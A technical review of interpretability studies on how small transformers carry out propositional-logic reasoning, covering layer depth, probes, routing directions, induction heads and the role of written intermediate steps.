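To find out how far additional layers can take direct answers, Vompa and Tammet trained networks with up to 128 layers, on the same RP problems up to proof depth 6 and with all of their changes to training. The table compares direct answers with a chain of thought from the same network on LP, in percent:

| Layers | Depth 0–6, direct | Depth 0–6, written | Depth 7–12, direct | Depth 7–12, written |
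|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

For proofs up to depth 6, the advantage of written steps disappears once the network has enough layers. Vompa and Tammet count the gap as closed when direct answers score within one percentage point of answers with written steps at every proof depth, and continue to do so in all larger networks. This takes 48 layers for LP, 24 for LP\* and 16 for RP.

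Making the network wider or training it longer did not have the same effect. An eight-layer network with 16 attention heads instead of four has roughly as many weights as the 128-layer network, but it scored 90.6% on LP. The original eight-layer network reached 87.2% after four times as many passes through the data. As in the earlier comparison of eight and 16 layers, adding layers helped only when the network also trained on written steps.

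On LP problems deeper than those in training, models of every size still do better with written steps. Sixteen layers are enough for twelve rounds of forward chaining, but the 16-layer network gets only 60.3% of the deeper problems right. On LP\*, going from 8 to 16 layers lowered accuracy at these depths from 82.8% to 67.9%. Evidently, a network with enough layers won't necessarily use them for rounds it never needed in training. A model that writes its steps can handle a longer proof by repeating a kind of step it learned in training.

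Larger problems are harder whether the network answers in one pass or writes out its steps. With up to 60 propositions, twice the training maximum, the 128-layer network answers 78.0% of the deeper LP problems correctly in one pass and 83.0% with written steps. On RP problems of this size and depth, the two methods are close from 32 layers on, and at 128 layers the network answers 88.9% correctly in one pass and 81.0% with written steps.

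This is partly because written steps become less reliable when there are more propositions. On LP problems with up to 60 propositions that stay within the trained proof depths, the 128-layer network scores 98.9% when it answers directly and 97.0% when it writes out steps. To show that a query isn't provable, the model has to write out everything that does follow, so larger problems can require longer text, with more chances for error.

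Differences between neighbouring network sizes may not mean much. The 96-layer network did worse than the 64-layer one on deeper problems, whether it answered directly or wrote out its steps. Training the largest network took about two weeks, compared with 12 hours for the eight-layer one.

Vompa and Tammet also applied the Procrustes probe at every token of the problem and used the F1 score to compare its readings with a solver's list of provable propositions. The F1 score is high only if the probe finds most of the provable propositions and raises few false alarms. On LP problems up to proof depth 6, the score rose as networks got deeper. This result favours forward chaining, since a network that only merged rules would not need to mark intermediate conclusions as established. It is also notable because training directly rewards only the network's outputs, not marking a proposition as provable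 where it appears in the problem.

### Reusing a single layer

The version of the network that applies one layer eight times is called a Universal Transformer. With MLPs, it averaged 95.9% on LP up to proof depth 6, while the version with eight different layers and MLPs averaged 89.1%. Without MLPs, the two designs performed about equally. The combination of a repeated layer and an MLP therefore seems to matter, but Vompa and Tammet didn't establish what the MLP does in it.

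The advantage disappears on longer proofs. At proof depths 7 to 12, both designs with MLPs score 63.4% on LP. This is partly expected, because eight repetitions allow at most eight rounds of forward chaining. A network with one repeated layer could in principle run more repetitions on a harder problem, but all these scores come from runs with eight repetitions.

At proof depth 6, the probe can read this network's answer to an LP problem only from about the sixth repetition, which is consistent with forward chaining. It can read the answer to an RP problem earlier, and Vompa and Tammet take this as a sign of shortcuts. In the one-premise experiment, they took early readability as support for rule combination. Either interpretation may be right, but the timing alone can't distinguish a network that combines rules from one that guesses early.

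### Why did the networks need so many layers?

Forward chaining needs six rounds for proof depth 6, and the hand-built network completes them with eight layers. The trained networks needed 48 layers to match written steps on LP, or eight for each round. Vompa and Tammet raise the question of why the trained networks need so many more layers, but don't claim to have answered it.

Rule combination could explain the large amount of computation, because the number of merged rules grows so quickly. But it wouldn't explain why the computation needs more layers rather than wider ones, or why intermediate conclusions become easier to read in deeper networks. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the networks may mix the two methods.

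They also discuss a reason why a single round might take several layers. The residual stream can store more features than it has numbers if the features share numbers, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature then interferes slightly with the others when the network reads it. If s out of n possible features are active at once, storing them takes on the order of s·log(n/s) numbers. Reading them reliably with a linear operation can take on the order of

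$$\frac{s^2}{\log s}\,\log\frac{n}{s}$$

Attention reads the residual stream linearly, so a vector may contain the information that three premises hold even though one attention step cannot retrieve it cleanly. Several layers could gradually remove the interference. This would help explain why the four-layer network already drops to 78% on three-premise problems of proof depth 3, even though it has one more layer than forward chaining needs. Vompa and Tammet suggest this as a possible mechanism but did not test it directly.

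The figure of 48 layers also depends on a strict standard of accuracy. The network already gets 96.6% of LP problems right with 16 layers and 99.3% with 24, so most of the additional layers are needed only to remove the last few errors. Vompa and Tammet describe the required number of layers as essentially exponential, but they trained all of these networks on the same range of proof depths. To establish how the number grows, they would have to train networks on several ranges and find the smallest adequate one for each.

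### What a causal test would add

All the evidence about what happens inside these networks comes from probes, so the marks for intermediate conclusions could be a by-product of some other computation. The later layers also may not depend on the answer that becomes readable at the query's position in layer 3.

Vompa and Tammet give two reasons for not tracing causes. First, Sutter and colleagues showed that any network can match any algorithm if the translation between them is flexible enough. Second, a network that mixes several methods has no single algorithm to compare it with. These are good reasons to distrust a match between a whole network and a whole algorithm, but activation patching doesn't require such a translation.

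For instance, an experimenter could use patching to distinguish between the two methods on the chain from A to E. A network that combines rules can work out A→E whether or not A is a fact. The experimenter would run an eight-layer network on a version of the problem in which an irrelevant fact G replaces A. After layer 6, they would overwrite the activation at G's position with one that represents A as a fact. This activation should come from a different problem, in which A is a fact but no chain leads to E, so that it can't already contain the answer.

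If the network had stored A→E, the two remaining layers could be enough to change the answer to "provable". Forward chaining would still need four more rounds, too many for two layers. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because a network that combines rules might also give it if it had stopped using the facts by layer 6.

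## How does a three-layer transformer find the right fact before it writes anything?

Vompa and Tammet read information out of their networks but did not test whether changing it would change the output. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) did both in *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, with a three-layer network and a much narrower task. The network writes short proofs and gets all of them right. Each proof starts with a fact, which the network has to find in a single pass because it has no written steps to read back yet. A revised version of the paper, *A Implies B*, is mainly about pretrained language models and moves the small network to the appendices.

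### Two chains and three candidates

Every problem has five rules, three facts and a query. In the paper's own example, they are:

- Rules: K→D, V→E, (D or E)→A, P→T, T→S
- Facts: K is true, V is false, P is true
- Query: A

The rules form two separate chains. In one, K and V lead through D and E to a rule that joins its premises with "or" and concludes A. In the other, P leads through T to S, and every rule has a single premise. Hong and colleagues call the first the logical-operator chain (here, the "operator chain") and the second the linear chain (here, the "plain chain"). Every problem contains one of each. The operator is either "and" or "or", and the query is always the last proposition of one of the chains.

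This uses the same logic as SimpleLogic, though it looks different. A rule with "or" is shorthand for two ordinary rules, D→A and E→A. Stating that V is false has the same effect as leaving V out of the facts, since no rule concludes V. That statement also doesn't make E false. The correct label for a proposition that doesn't follow is "undetermined".

The network has to write a minimal proof. In the example, it writes that K is true, that K implies D, so D is true, and that D or E implies A, so A is true. It must not mention V, because K is enough. With "and", a single false premise is enough to show that A doesn't follow, so the proof starts from the false one. The correct first proposition therefore depends on the operator and on both truth values:

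| K and V | Operator is "or" | Operator is "and" |
|---|---|---|
| both true | either one | either one, then the other |
| one true, one false | the true one | the false one |
| both false | either one, then the other | either one |

The first token is the hard part of the proof. To write K, the network has to go back from A to D and E, and from there to K and V. It then has to compare the two truth values and take the operator into account. Once it has written K, it can find the next rule by looking for one with K as its premise. The final truth value is easier still, and a linear probe can read it from the residual stream after layer 2 with 100% accuracy when the rest of the proof is in the input.

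A query about S needs less work because the proof starts with P whether P is true or false. The network can ignore the truth values, but it still has to go back through two rules.

The task also rules out some shortcuts. All problems have the same number of rules and facts, so the counts that helped BERT on RP problems are useless here. The rules and facts appear in random order within their sections, so a network can't identify K by its position. Memorising won't work either. Hong and colleagues trained each network on 2 million problems, but they drew the propositions from a pool of 80, which gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ways to fill the eight places in a problem.

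### The smallest network that makes no mistakes

The network is a small transformer similar to GPT-2, with causal attention, vectors of 768 numbers, and three layers of three attention heads each. Hong and colleagues tried several sizes, and this was the smallest that reached 100% accuracy on test problems, where an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. Training three-layer networks with two heads per layer sometimes failed, and when it succeeded they typically got above 97%. All three training runs with three heads per layer succeeded.

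The network has no MLPs because they were unnecessary and would have complicated the analysis. Attention therefore has to do all the computation, including "and" and "or". This is less surprising given that Vompa and Tammet's standard network also has no MLPs.

The prompt gives the rules, then the facts, then the query, so the positions in the rule section can't receive information about the facts or the query. Most of the analysis concerns two later positions. The query position is the token that names the queried proposition, A or S. The answer position is the last token of the prompt, where the network predicts the first token of its proof.

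### A signal for the type of chain

Hong and colleagues first examined the output of layer 2 at the query position. They took 200 problems, half with queries about the plain chain and half about the operator chain, and measured the angles between pairs of output vectors. Vectors for the same type of query pointed in similar directions, while those for different types pointed in roughly opposite directions.

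Attention in layer 3 differs just as clearly. When the query is about the plain chain, the heads at the answer position put over 90% of their attention on the query position, averaged over 1,000 test problems. When the query is about the operator chain, they put less than 5% there and attend to the rules and facts instead.

To see whether these two observations were related, Hong and colleagues averaged the output of layer 2 over 1,000 problems with queries about the plain chain. Because the propositions differ from problem to problem, averaging mostly cancels out anything specific to P or S and leaves what the problems have in common. They call this average the routing direction and tested it by adding it to the network's activations or subtracting it from them.

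Subtracting it made the network consistently write the correct first token for the *operator* chain on 500 new problems with queries about the plain chain. In the example, the query would be S, and the network would begin with K instead of P.

This is the best evidence in the study, because the intervention made the network give the right answer to a different question. Almost any damage to layer 2 could have produced wrong answers, but getting this answer requires the correct operator and truth values. It's hard to see how the intervention could have this effect unless the routing direction controls which of two computations determines the output.

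The result also indicates that the second computation doesn't need the name of the queried proposition. The query in these problems is still S, not A, yet the network finds the right start for a proof of A. It can do this because every problem has only one operator chain.

Hong and colleagues describe the signal as a switch controlled by its sign, positive for the plain chain and negative for the operator chain. The subtraction experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Subtracting the average from vectors of the same kind leaves a signal close to zero on average, rather than the negative value that a real query about the operator chain produces, yet the network still switched. So layer 3 may simply work on the operator chain unless it receives a positive signal. That default would make sense, because 80% of the training queries were about the operator chain.

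### The plain chain: find the answer early, then copy it

If layer 3 attends almost entirely to the query position, that position should already hold the answer. Hong and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the start of the plain chain (P in the example) from the residual stream at the query position after layer 2, and the probe was right on more than 97% of 5,000 test problems. Layer 3 would then only have to copy P to the answer position.

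A second probe, trained in the same way to predict the correct start of the operator chain, got around 94% on its training examples but only about 27% on test problems. It had memorised the training examples without finding a pattern that carries over to new ones. With 768 inputs and 80 possible outputs, the probe has over 60,000 weights, which is enough to memorise a few thousand problems. That would normally be a reason to distrust a low score, but the first probe was just as large and didn't have this problem.

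In a further test, the query was about the operator chain, and Hong and colleagues used probes to look for the start of the plain chain. They tried every layer and every position from the query onwards. The best probe was right 32.7% of the time, while picking one of the three listed propositions at random would be right 33.3% of the time. The probes may have learned which propositions appear in the facts, but apparently not which of them starts the plain chain.

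Together, these scores suggest that the network makes the plain chain's answer available only when the query requires it. They would be hard to explain if the layers always computed both answers and kept both in the residual stream. However, low scores from linear probes don't prove that the information is absent.

The evidence for the copying step is indirect. P is readable at the query position, layer 3 attends there, and the output is always P, so copying is by far the most likely explanation. A direct test would take two problems with different plain chains, swap their vectors at the query position before layer 3, and check whether each run now writes the other problem's starting proposition. Hong and colleagues don't report such a test for the small network.

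They also don't explain how the first two layers find P. Going from S to P takes two steps, but in the model of attention that Tian and colleagues analysed, two layers can follow only one. The network must be using something that this model leaves out. Two of the three propositions in the facts always belong to the operator chain, so the network could in principle find P by elimination. It might also use information about positions to combine lookups in ways that Tian and colleagues don't consider. The 97% therefore doesn't establish that the network follows T→S and P→T one after the other.

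### The operator chain: narrow it down, then match

When the query is about the operator chain, the answer is not yet linearly readable after layer 2, Hong and colleagues report. They trained a probe to predict the correct first token from the residual stream at the answer position after that layer. It could not reliably find the answer, but it always predicted a proposition that the facts list as true when the operator was "or", and a false one when it was "and". In the example, it could predict K or P but not V.

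They call this a partial answer. The first two layers seem to identify which truth value to look for and which propositions have it, but not which of those propositions belong to the operator chain. A probe on layer 3's attention output predicts the complete answer with 100% accuracy.

Other probes identify the operator with over 95% accuracy after layer 1 and over 98% after layer 2. In layer 3, only one of the three heads attends much to the facts. The other two attend mainly to the rules, and a probe on their combined output identifies both starting propositions of the operator chain, K and V, in more than 98% of test problems.

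These two heads read positions that come before the facts and the query, so what the network stores there can't depend on either. It must have extracted the structure of the operator chain from the rules alone. This fits the subtraction experiment well, because if the network computes this information in the rule section of every problem, it will be available even when the query is S.

Layer 3 then has to combine two pieces of information: K and P have the right truth value, and K and V start the operator chain. Only K is on both lists. Simple addition would be enough to find it. Suppose a proposition gets one point for having the right truth value and two points for starting the operator chain:

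| Proposition | Right truth value for "or" | Starts the operator chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| V | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 |

K scores highest, and the same scoring handles all the other cases. K and V always score higher than P, and if only one of them has the right truth value, it scores higher than the other. The second criterion has to count for more than the first. With equal weights, a problem with "or" in which K and V are false and P is true would end in a three-way tie. None of this would require an MLP, because attention heads already add their outputs to the residual stream and the last step of the network picks the token with the highest score.

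It is uncertain whether the network does anything like this. Hong and colleagues suspect a matching step of this general kind, but they state in a footnote that their evidence doesn't fully validate it. They know what a probe can read from the heads and where the heads attend, but they don't report switching off the two rule-reading heads, or replacing those heads' output with their output on another problem, to see whether the network then picks the wrong proposition.

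### Swapping the operator

A causal experiment tested one part of this account on 10,000 pairs of problems that were identical except for the operator, which was "or" in one and "and" in the other. The researchers ran the network on one problem from each pair and replaced the residual stream at the answer position after layer 2 with the vector from its partner. If layer 3 didn't use the operator information in that vector, accuracy would have stayed at 100%. It fell to 70.87%, with a standard deviation of 3.91 points over three repetitions.

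The 29-point drop is larger than it looks, because swapping the operator can do harm only when one of K and V is true and the other false. When both are true or both are false, either one is a correct first token with either operator. If Hong and colleagues drew each truth value with equal probability and every query was about the operator chain, K and V differ in half of all problems, and a network that relied entirely on the swapped vector would score 50%. By this estimate, the swap changed the outcome in nearly three fifths of the problems where it could.

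In the remaining problems, the network presumably got the right operator from elsewhere. The swap affected only one position, and the heads in layer 3 still read the rule section, which contains the original "and" or "or". The swapped position and the rule section therefore give different operators in these runs, and it isn't clear what determines which one the network uses.

The experiment shows that the residual stream at the answer position influences the choice. But the vector from the partner problem carries both the operator and the partial answer, so layer 3 might use the fact that the operator is *and*, the list of false propositions, or a mixture. Hong and colleagues also report only the accuracy, not what the network wrote in the failed cases. If it switched from K to V, as the account predicts, that would be much better evidence than if it sometimes wrote P.

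### Why the switch works in only one direction

Hong and colleagues also tested the routing direction in reverse, by adding it to the output of layer 2 on 500 problems with queries about the operator chain. As expected, the heads in layer 3 put over 95% of their attention on the query position. But on more than 90% of the problems, the network did not write the correct start of the plain chain.

The account of the plain chain offers a good explanation. With an ordinary query about S, layer 2 writes both the routing signal and the proposition P at the query position. The routing direction is an average over many problems, so it contains the signal but no particular proposition. Adding this direction makes layer 3 attend to a position where the network hasn't stored P. The probe also supports this explanation, since it found the start of the plain chain only 32.7% of the time in such problems.

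On this reading, the routing direction controls where layer 3 attends, but changing it does not make layers 1 and 2 perform the computation they would have done for a different query. The subtraction experiment succeeded because the operator chain does not need that computation at the query position. The information layer 3 needs for this chain is already in the rules, the facts and the answer position.

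Another possible explanation is that adding a vector to the activation pushed it into a region that never occurs in normal use, and the later computation then failed for reasons unrelated to how the network usually works. The attention pattern looks normal for a query about the plain chain, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

A cleaner experiment could distinguish between the two. It would run the network on two versions of one problem, one with the query A and the other with the query S. In the run with A, it would replace the whole vector at the query position, just before layer 3, with the one from the run with S. The network produces this replacement vector in normal operation, and the vector contains P as well as the routing signal. If layer 3 just copies what is stored there, the network should write P. If it still doesn't write P, the network must need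 something beyond the signal and the stored answer, and the account of the plain chain is incomplete.

The evidence for the two directions of the switch is much stronger for the operator chain, where changing one vector produces the correct answer. For the plain chain, changing that vector produces the expected attention but a wrong answer, and the claim that layer 3 copies P depends on the probe.

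### A circuit for two templates

The routing signal may exist because of how the task is designed. Every problem has exactly one operator chain and one plain chain, and the query is always the end of one of them, so the network can learn a two-way switch that uses the query to choose between the chains. Such a switch would not work in SimpleLogic, where the query can be any proposition and the network has to find the rules that lead to it.

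The subtraction experiment suggests that the small network never learned to do this for the operator chain. If a problem had two operator chains, one ending in A and the other in B, the signal "operator chain" would no longer determine the answer, and the network would have to look up A among the conclusions. It might learn to do that with the same number of layers or a few more, but the circuit would probably look different.

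The mix of training queries may also affect which circuit the network learns. Because 80% of queries are about the operator chain, the network benefits from preparing that chain's answer in every problem and treating the plain chain as the exception. A network trained on equal numbers of each query might handle the two chains differently. Hong and colleagues don't report training one with a different mix, and they don't say whether their other two successful runs with three heads produced the same circuit.

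Their tests on small networks varied the network's size but always used the same problem template, with two rules in each chain. Their experiments with the pretrained models Mistral and Gemma used chains of only one rule, and they leave longer chains to future work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and Pan, 2026) covered eleven categories of logical rule, but only in the pretrained model Qwen3.

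Giving the trained network a longer problem wouldn't fairly test its way of tracing rules. The network learned a separate vector for each position in the text, and the rule, fact and query sections have the same length in every training problem. The query is therefore always at the same position, and a head can find it from its position alone. In a longer problem, the query would move, and the last positions might have vectors that training never adjusted. The network could fail for either reason, even if its way of tracing rules would have worked.

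To test whether the switch is more than an adaptation to two templates, an experimenter would have to train new networks on problems with chains of varying length and more than one operator chain, then repeat the subtraction. If a single direction still redirected the network from one chain to another, the switch would be more than such an adaptation. If each queried proposition needed a different direction, the query position would hold the proposition's name, and layer 3 would have to look it up in the rules.

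## How do attention heads join one rule to the next, and what do written steps change?

Once Hong and colleagues' network has written its first token, it only has to find the next rule at each step. Maltoni and Ferrara (*Deductive Logic in Language Models*, 2026) traced such lookups in an even smaller network, which takes its starting proposition from the query and writes out the whole chain. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, 2025) studied a network that has to join two rules before it writes anything. These last two networks rely on induction heads or something very close to them.

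### Induction heads as rule matchers

If the problem contains A→B and the current token is A, an induction head finds the earlier A and returns B. It can thus apply any single-premise rule.

Retrieving B at the second A in the sequence A B … A takes two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information at first, so a head at the second A has nothing to match. In the first layer, a head at B's position attends to the token before it and copies A into B's position. In the second layer, a head at the second A matches that copy and retrieves B.

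To chain rules, a network has to feed the result of one lookup into the next, which takes more than applying single rules. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a transformer that was trained on adjacent pairs. Its induction heads solved this task without representing the transitive relation that links pairs further apart.

### Writing out a chain of rules

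Each problem in Maltoni and Ferrara's main task has five rules with one premise each, and the query is a sixth rule. In their example, the rules are C→D, A→B, B→C, E→F and D→E. The query is A→F, which is the same as asking whether F is provable once A is added as a fact. The network has to write A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, and then 1 for "follows". If C→K replaces C→D, the chain stops at K, and the correct output is A→B, B→C, C→K, blanks for the two missing rules, and 0.

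The rules never form loops, and at most one chain leads from the query's premise to its conclusion. Each proposition is one of 20 letters, which allows about 469 billion different problems.

The network has two layers with one attention head each, no MLPs, and 144,384 weights. It trained on only 3,072 problems and solved close to 100% of 1,024 new ones, with an answer counted as correct only if every token was right. Only about 20% of training runs reached that accuracy within 250 passes through the data, compared with 80% for the full architecture, which has six layers, eight heads per layer, and MLPs. The circuit below comes from successful runs of the small version, which differed only in minor ways.

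Layer 1 copies letters by position, whatever the letters are. In each given rule, it copies the premise two places forward to the conclusion, so the position of B in A→B also holds A. In the text that the network has written, it copies each letter one place forward, onto the arrow or comma that follows. Layer 2 then does the searching:

| Last token so far | Letter copied to its position | What the network searches for | Next token |
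|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | A, from the query | – | A |
| arrow after A | A | a given conclusion that holds a copy of A | B |
| comma after A→B | B | a given rule with the premise B | B |
| arrow after B | B | a given conclusion that holds a copy of B | C |
| dash after the full chain | F, from the query | F among the conclusions written so far | 1 |

The second row shows an ordinary induction head completing a rule. The third row joins one rule to the next. Its search starts from B and returns B, which the comma's position already holds, so the search probably serves to detect whether there is a next rule. In the broken chain, no rule has K as its premise, and the network has to write a blank instead of repeating K.

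When the model makes its final decision, F can be in any of five places because the chain may have one to five rules. The head attends weakly to all five places. In four of them, it reads the copy of the conclusion on the following comma instead of the conclusion itself.

### Why the circuit needs fixed positions

Layer 2's only head must carry out different searches for the same letter. In the example, B occurs as the conclusion of A→B and as the premise of B→C, and there is a copy of it at C. After an arrow, the head should match the copy, and after a comma, it should match the premise, but the letter alone doesn't distinguish them.

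The rigid format solves this problem. Premises always stand at the same places in the text, so the learned position vectors can mark them. When Maltoni and Ferrara decoded the residual stream at the premises of the given rules, the comma was the second most likely token, which may be a trace of such a mark. There is also a comma at the position the head searches from, so the head may match the letter and the comma together.

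If so, the network has learned to chain rules in one layout. One extra character near the start of the problem would shift every later rule to positions where the marks are wrong.

### Reading queries, keys and values

Maltoni and Ferrara decoded the residual stream with the logit lens, which compares the stream with the network's output vectors and ranks the tokens by how well they match. This method doesn't work directly on a head's query, key and value vectors, because the head makes them by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix W. One has to undo that multiplication first.

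Any such matrix can be factored as W = UΣVᵀ. U and V only rotate or reflect vectors, and Σ contains the singular values, which give the strength with which W passes on each direction of the residual stream. Inverting W exactly would be no help. In this network W is a 128 × 128 matrix that typically loses nothing, so its inverse would return the entire residual stream, including everything the head barely uses. Maltoni and Ferrara therefore keep only the k largest singular values and apply the *truncated pseudoinverse*

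$$W_k^{+}=V_k\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,U_k^{\top}$$

to the query, key or value vector. The result is a vector in the residual stream's own coordinates that mainly contains what the head passes on strongly, and the logit lens can rank tokens from it.

The method involves some tuning, because Maltoni and Ferrara haven't yet found a way to choose automatically how many directions to keep. It worked best on queries and values with about 50 of the 128 directions, but keys needed about 110, so it filters out very little for keys.

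On 4,096 new problems, the head put 99.2% of its attention on the expected position when completing a rule and 99.8% when joining rules. The expected letter almost always ranked first in the decoded queries, keys and values, with average ranks between 1.000 and 1.040.

All of this evidence comes from observing the network without switching off or patching any part of it, which can mislead. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, the head whose removal did the most damage had only a weak induction pattern, and removing any other single head had little effect.

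Such surprises are less likely in a network this small. When layer 2's only head puts 99% of its attention on one position, the layer can add almost nothing except the value from that position. At the arrow after A, nothing else supplies B, so the evidence for rule completion is strong. The evidence for rule joining is weaker because the comma already holds B, so the network might write B even without the search. Blocking that one attention link would settle the question. If the network then wrote a blank, that would show that the search makes it continue.

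The circuit for the final decision also forms separately. In one training run, the network wrote every chain correctly after 50 passes through the data, but its final 1 or 0, which indicates whether the conclusion follows, was right only 54.7% of the time. The decision became reliable about 15 passes later.

### What happens without the written steps

Maltoni and Ferrara also trained networks to output only the final 1 or 0. They gave these networks six layers, eight heads per layer and MLPs, and raised the number of problems from about 4,000 to 150,000. The networks memorised the answers, getting nearly all the training problems right but doing no better than guessing on new ones. Six layers would have been enough to follow a chain of five rules, so the architecture was not the obstacle.

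The result was different with an earlier version of the generator, in which every provable problem used all five rules in its chain and every unprovable one contained an extra letter that broke the chain. A network with only two layers learned this version from 36,864 problems without written steps, and it had no induction heads. Further tests showed that it counted the different letters in each problem, since problems with answer 0 always had one more.

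This is the same kind of shortcut as counting rules in SimpleLogic, but here the researchers identified exactly what the network counted. When the training data included written steps, the same biased problems did little harm. The network behaved much like the one described above, presumably because counting letters doesn't help it write A→B.

Results were similar on the second task, which was to write the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. Networks that had to answer only whether such a path exists scored 80–90% at first. After Maltoni and Ferrara removed a bias in how the generator numbered the nodes, the networks' scores fell to 50–60%.

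This task also shows that written steps help a shallow network only if it can find each step with a simple lookup. A two-layer network wrote paths from leaf to root with 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the data. From root to leaf, where a node may have two children and the right choice depends on the rest of the path, it reached only 54% after 50 passes. A six-layer network learned the harder direction. Maltoni and Ferrara believe the written paths let it progress naturally from easier to harder cases, since it first learned short paths and the nodes closest to the leaf.

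### Two rules in one pass

Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer network with one attention head per layer. Every problem contains five chains of two rules, such as A→B and B→C, or D→E and E→F. Rules from different chains are mixed together, but the first rule of a chain always comes before the second. The last token is the first premise of one chain, say A, and the network has to output C without first writing B. The other four chains are distractors.

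The trained network solves this almost perfectly, in three stages:

1. In layer 1, each conclusion receives a copy of its premise, so B's position also holds A, and C's position also holds B.
2. In layer 2, the last position searches for the copy of A, finds it at B's position, and copies B.
3. In layer 3, the last position searches for the copy of B, finds it at C's position, and outputs C.

The model chains forward, applying one rule per layer after the first, so a chain of k rules needs k+1 layers. Skipping all the MLPs barely changed its accuracy, which is causal evidence that the attention heads do the chaining.

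The network could also have combined the rules. In layer 2, C's position could have used its copy of B to find A→B and fetch A. That would have produced A→C, which layer 3 could have used to go from A to C in one lookup. Guo and colleagues point out that the network used chaining even though combining rules takes fewer layers in general. With only two rules, however, both methods take three layers. The networks of Sanford and colleagues, which had to follow up to 16 steps with at most six layers, did learn to combine rules.

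### From guessing to chaining

For roughly the first 400 training steps, the network learned to output the end of *some* chain, giving C and F about equal probability. Around step 800, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Guo and colleagues also found that, in the guessing phase, the network's last position attends equally to all conclusions. Each conclusion adds a positive score for itself and negative scores for the premises that came before it. B gets a positive score as the conclusion of A→B, but the negative scores from B→C and later rules cancel it. C is never a premise, so its score isn't cancelled. The network therefore favors propositions that occur as a conclusion and never as a premise, which is always true of the answer. This shortcut narrows the choice to five candidates without connecting any of them to A.

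To explain the abrupt change, Guo and colleagues built a model with only three adjustable numbers. α controls how strongly layer 1 copies premises, β the first lookup and γ the second. Each attention weight has the form

$$S(u)=\frac{e^{u}}{e^{u}+M}$$

where M stands for the competing positions. The weights of the three stages are then

$$w_1=S(\alpha),\qquad w_2=S(\beta\,w_1),\qquad w_3=S(\gamma\,w_1w_2)$$

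and the error falls as w₃ rises. At the start, w₁ and w₂ are small. Increasing γ has almost no effect, because the model multiplies it by both of them, and increasing α or β achieves little while γ is near zero. Once all three have grown a little, each makes the others more useful, and they rise together.

Trained on its own, this model made no progress for about 1,000 steps and then improved suddenly. It had no guessing phase because it lacks a guessing mechanism. Guo and colleagues conclude that the guessing mechanism causes the slow early progress and the chaining mechanism causes the sudden improvement.

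The simulation shows that learning three dependent stages is enough to produce a jump. It is weaker evidence about the transformer, because the researchers built the small model to contain only the mechanism they had proposed. They also trained the small model with a different method, so the similar timing of the two jumps means little. A direct test would replace B with E at the last position after layer 2 and check whether the transformer then outputs F.

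The simulation helps clarify when layer 1 starts copying, which is uncertain. The main text describes this copying as already present in the guessing phase, but the attention maps from step 400 show layer 1 attending evenly to all earlier tokens. That fits better with all three stages forming together.

Guo and colleagues' network learned to chain in one pass from final answers alone, while Maltoni and Ferrara's networks didn't, but their tasks and training differed. It had to join two rules instead of up to five, and its answer was one of 30 symbols, which gives more guidance than a 1 or 0. It also received 512 new problems at every training step, so it had seen about 400,000 by the time of the jump and never saw the same set twice. Maltoni and Ferrara's networks trained repeatedly on at most 150,000 problems, which made memorising them worthwhile. Their failure therefore doesn't show that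 a network needs written steps to learn chains of five rules.

### One lookup used again, or a new one in every layer

Both networks compare a proposition they have just reached with the premises of the given rules. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, show why written steps make this comparison easier. They trained a three-layer network on a similar two-step task and examined the matrices that make a match possible.

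In a single pass, the last position has to hold A, B and C at once without mixing them up. Each layer writes its result through a different matrix, which puts the result in a separate part of the residual stream that Wang and colleagues call a buffer. Suppose $M_{\text{prev}}$ is the matrix through which the previous layer wrote B to the last position, and $M_1$ is the one through which layer 1 copied the premise B next to C. The query and key matrices of the current layer, combined into a single matrix $Q$, then have to satisfy

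$$M_{\text{prev}}\;Q\;M_1^{\top}\approx I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The head then scores a match by comparing the two original symbols, and the score is high only if they are the same. But $M_{\text{prev}}$ is different in each layer, so every layer has to learn its own $Q$.

When the network writes B, B becomes a token at the end of the text. The next pass starts again from layer 1, and the same matrices that found B can find C. Two layers are therefore enough, in principle, for any number of written steps, while L layers allow L−1 steps in a single pass if each layer follows one rule. Maltoni and Ferrara's network reuses its matrices this way, with a single head in layer 2 doing every lookup in the chain. In transformers that write out their reasoning, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024, *Iteration Head*) also found attention heads that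 specialise in repeating a step.

The reuse may also help explain why joint training worked for Vompa and Tammet, since every written step trains the same lookup.

If the equation holds, matching should also work for symbols the network has never seen, because the identity matrix treats all vectors alike. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the middle symbol of the chain (B in A→B→C) with one that never occurred in training. The network solved more than 82% of these problems, compared with 100% when all the symbols were familiar. During training, accuracy rose as the matrices came to fit the equation more closely. This is good evidence that the network learned a general matching operation rather than a list of pairs, although the remaining errors suggest the match is only approximate.

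### Rules with several premises, and larger problems

An induction head matches only one premise, so it can't by itself apply a rule like B∧C→D. Pan and colleagues hand-built a transformer for 3-SAT that writes out its steps and can handle such rules. It treats B∧C→D as the equivalent statement "B is false, or C is false, or D is true". At each step, it counts how many of the three options are still open. Once B and C are established, only "D is true" remains, so D must hold. One attention head followed by an MLP can do this for all the rules in parallel. When every rule is a definite clause, this amounts to one round of forward chaining.

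Pan and colleagues trained transformers with 70 million and 160 million weights on a solver's written steps for 500,000 formulas. On formulas of the sizes seen in training, the models' final answers were right at least 99.1% of the time, whichever of three sampling methods had produced the training and test formulas.

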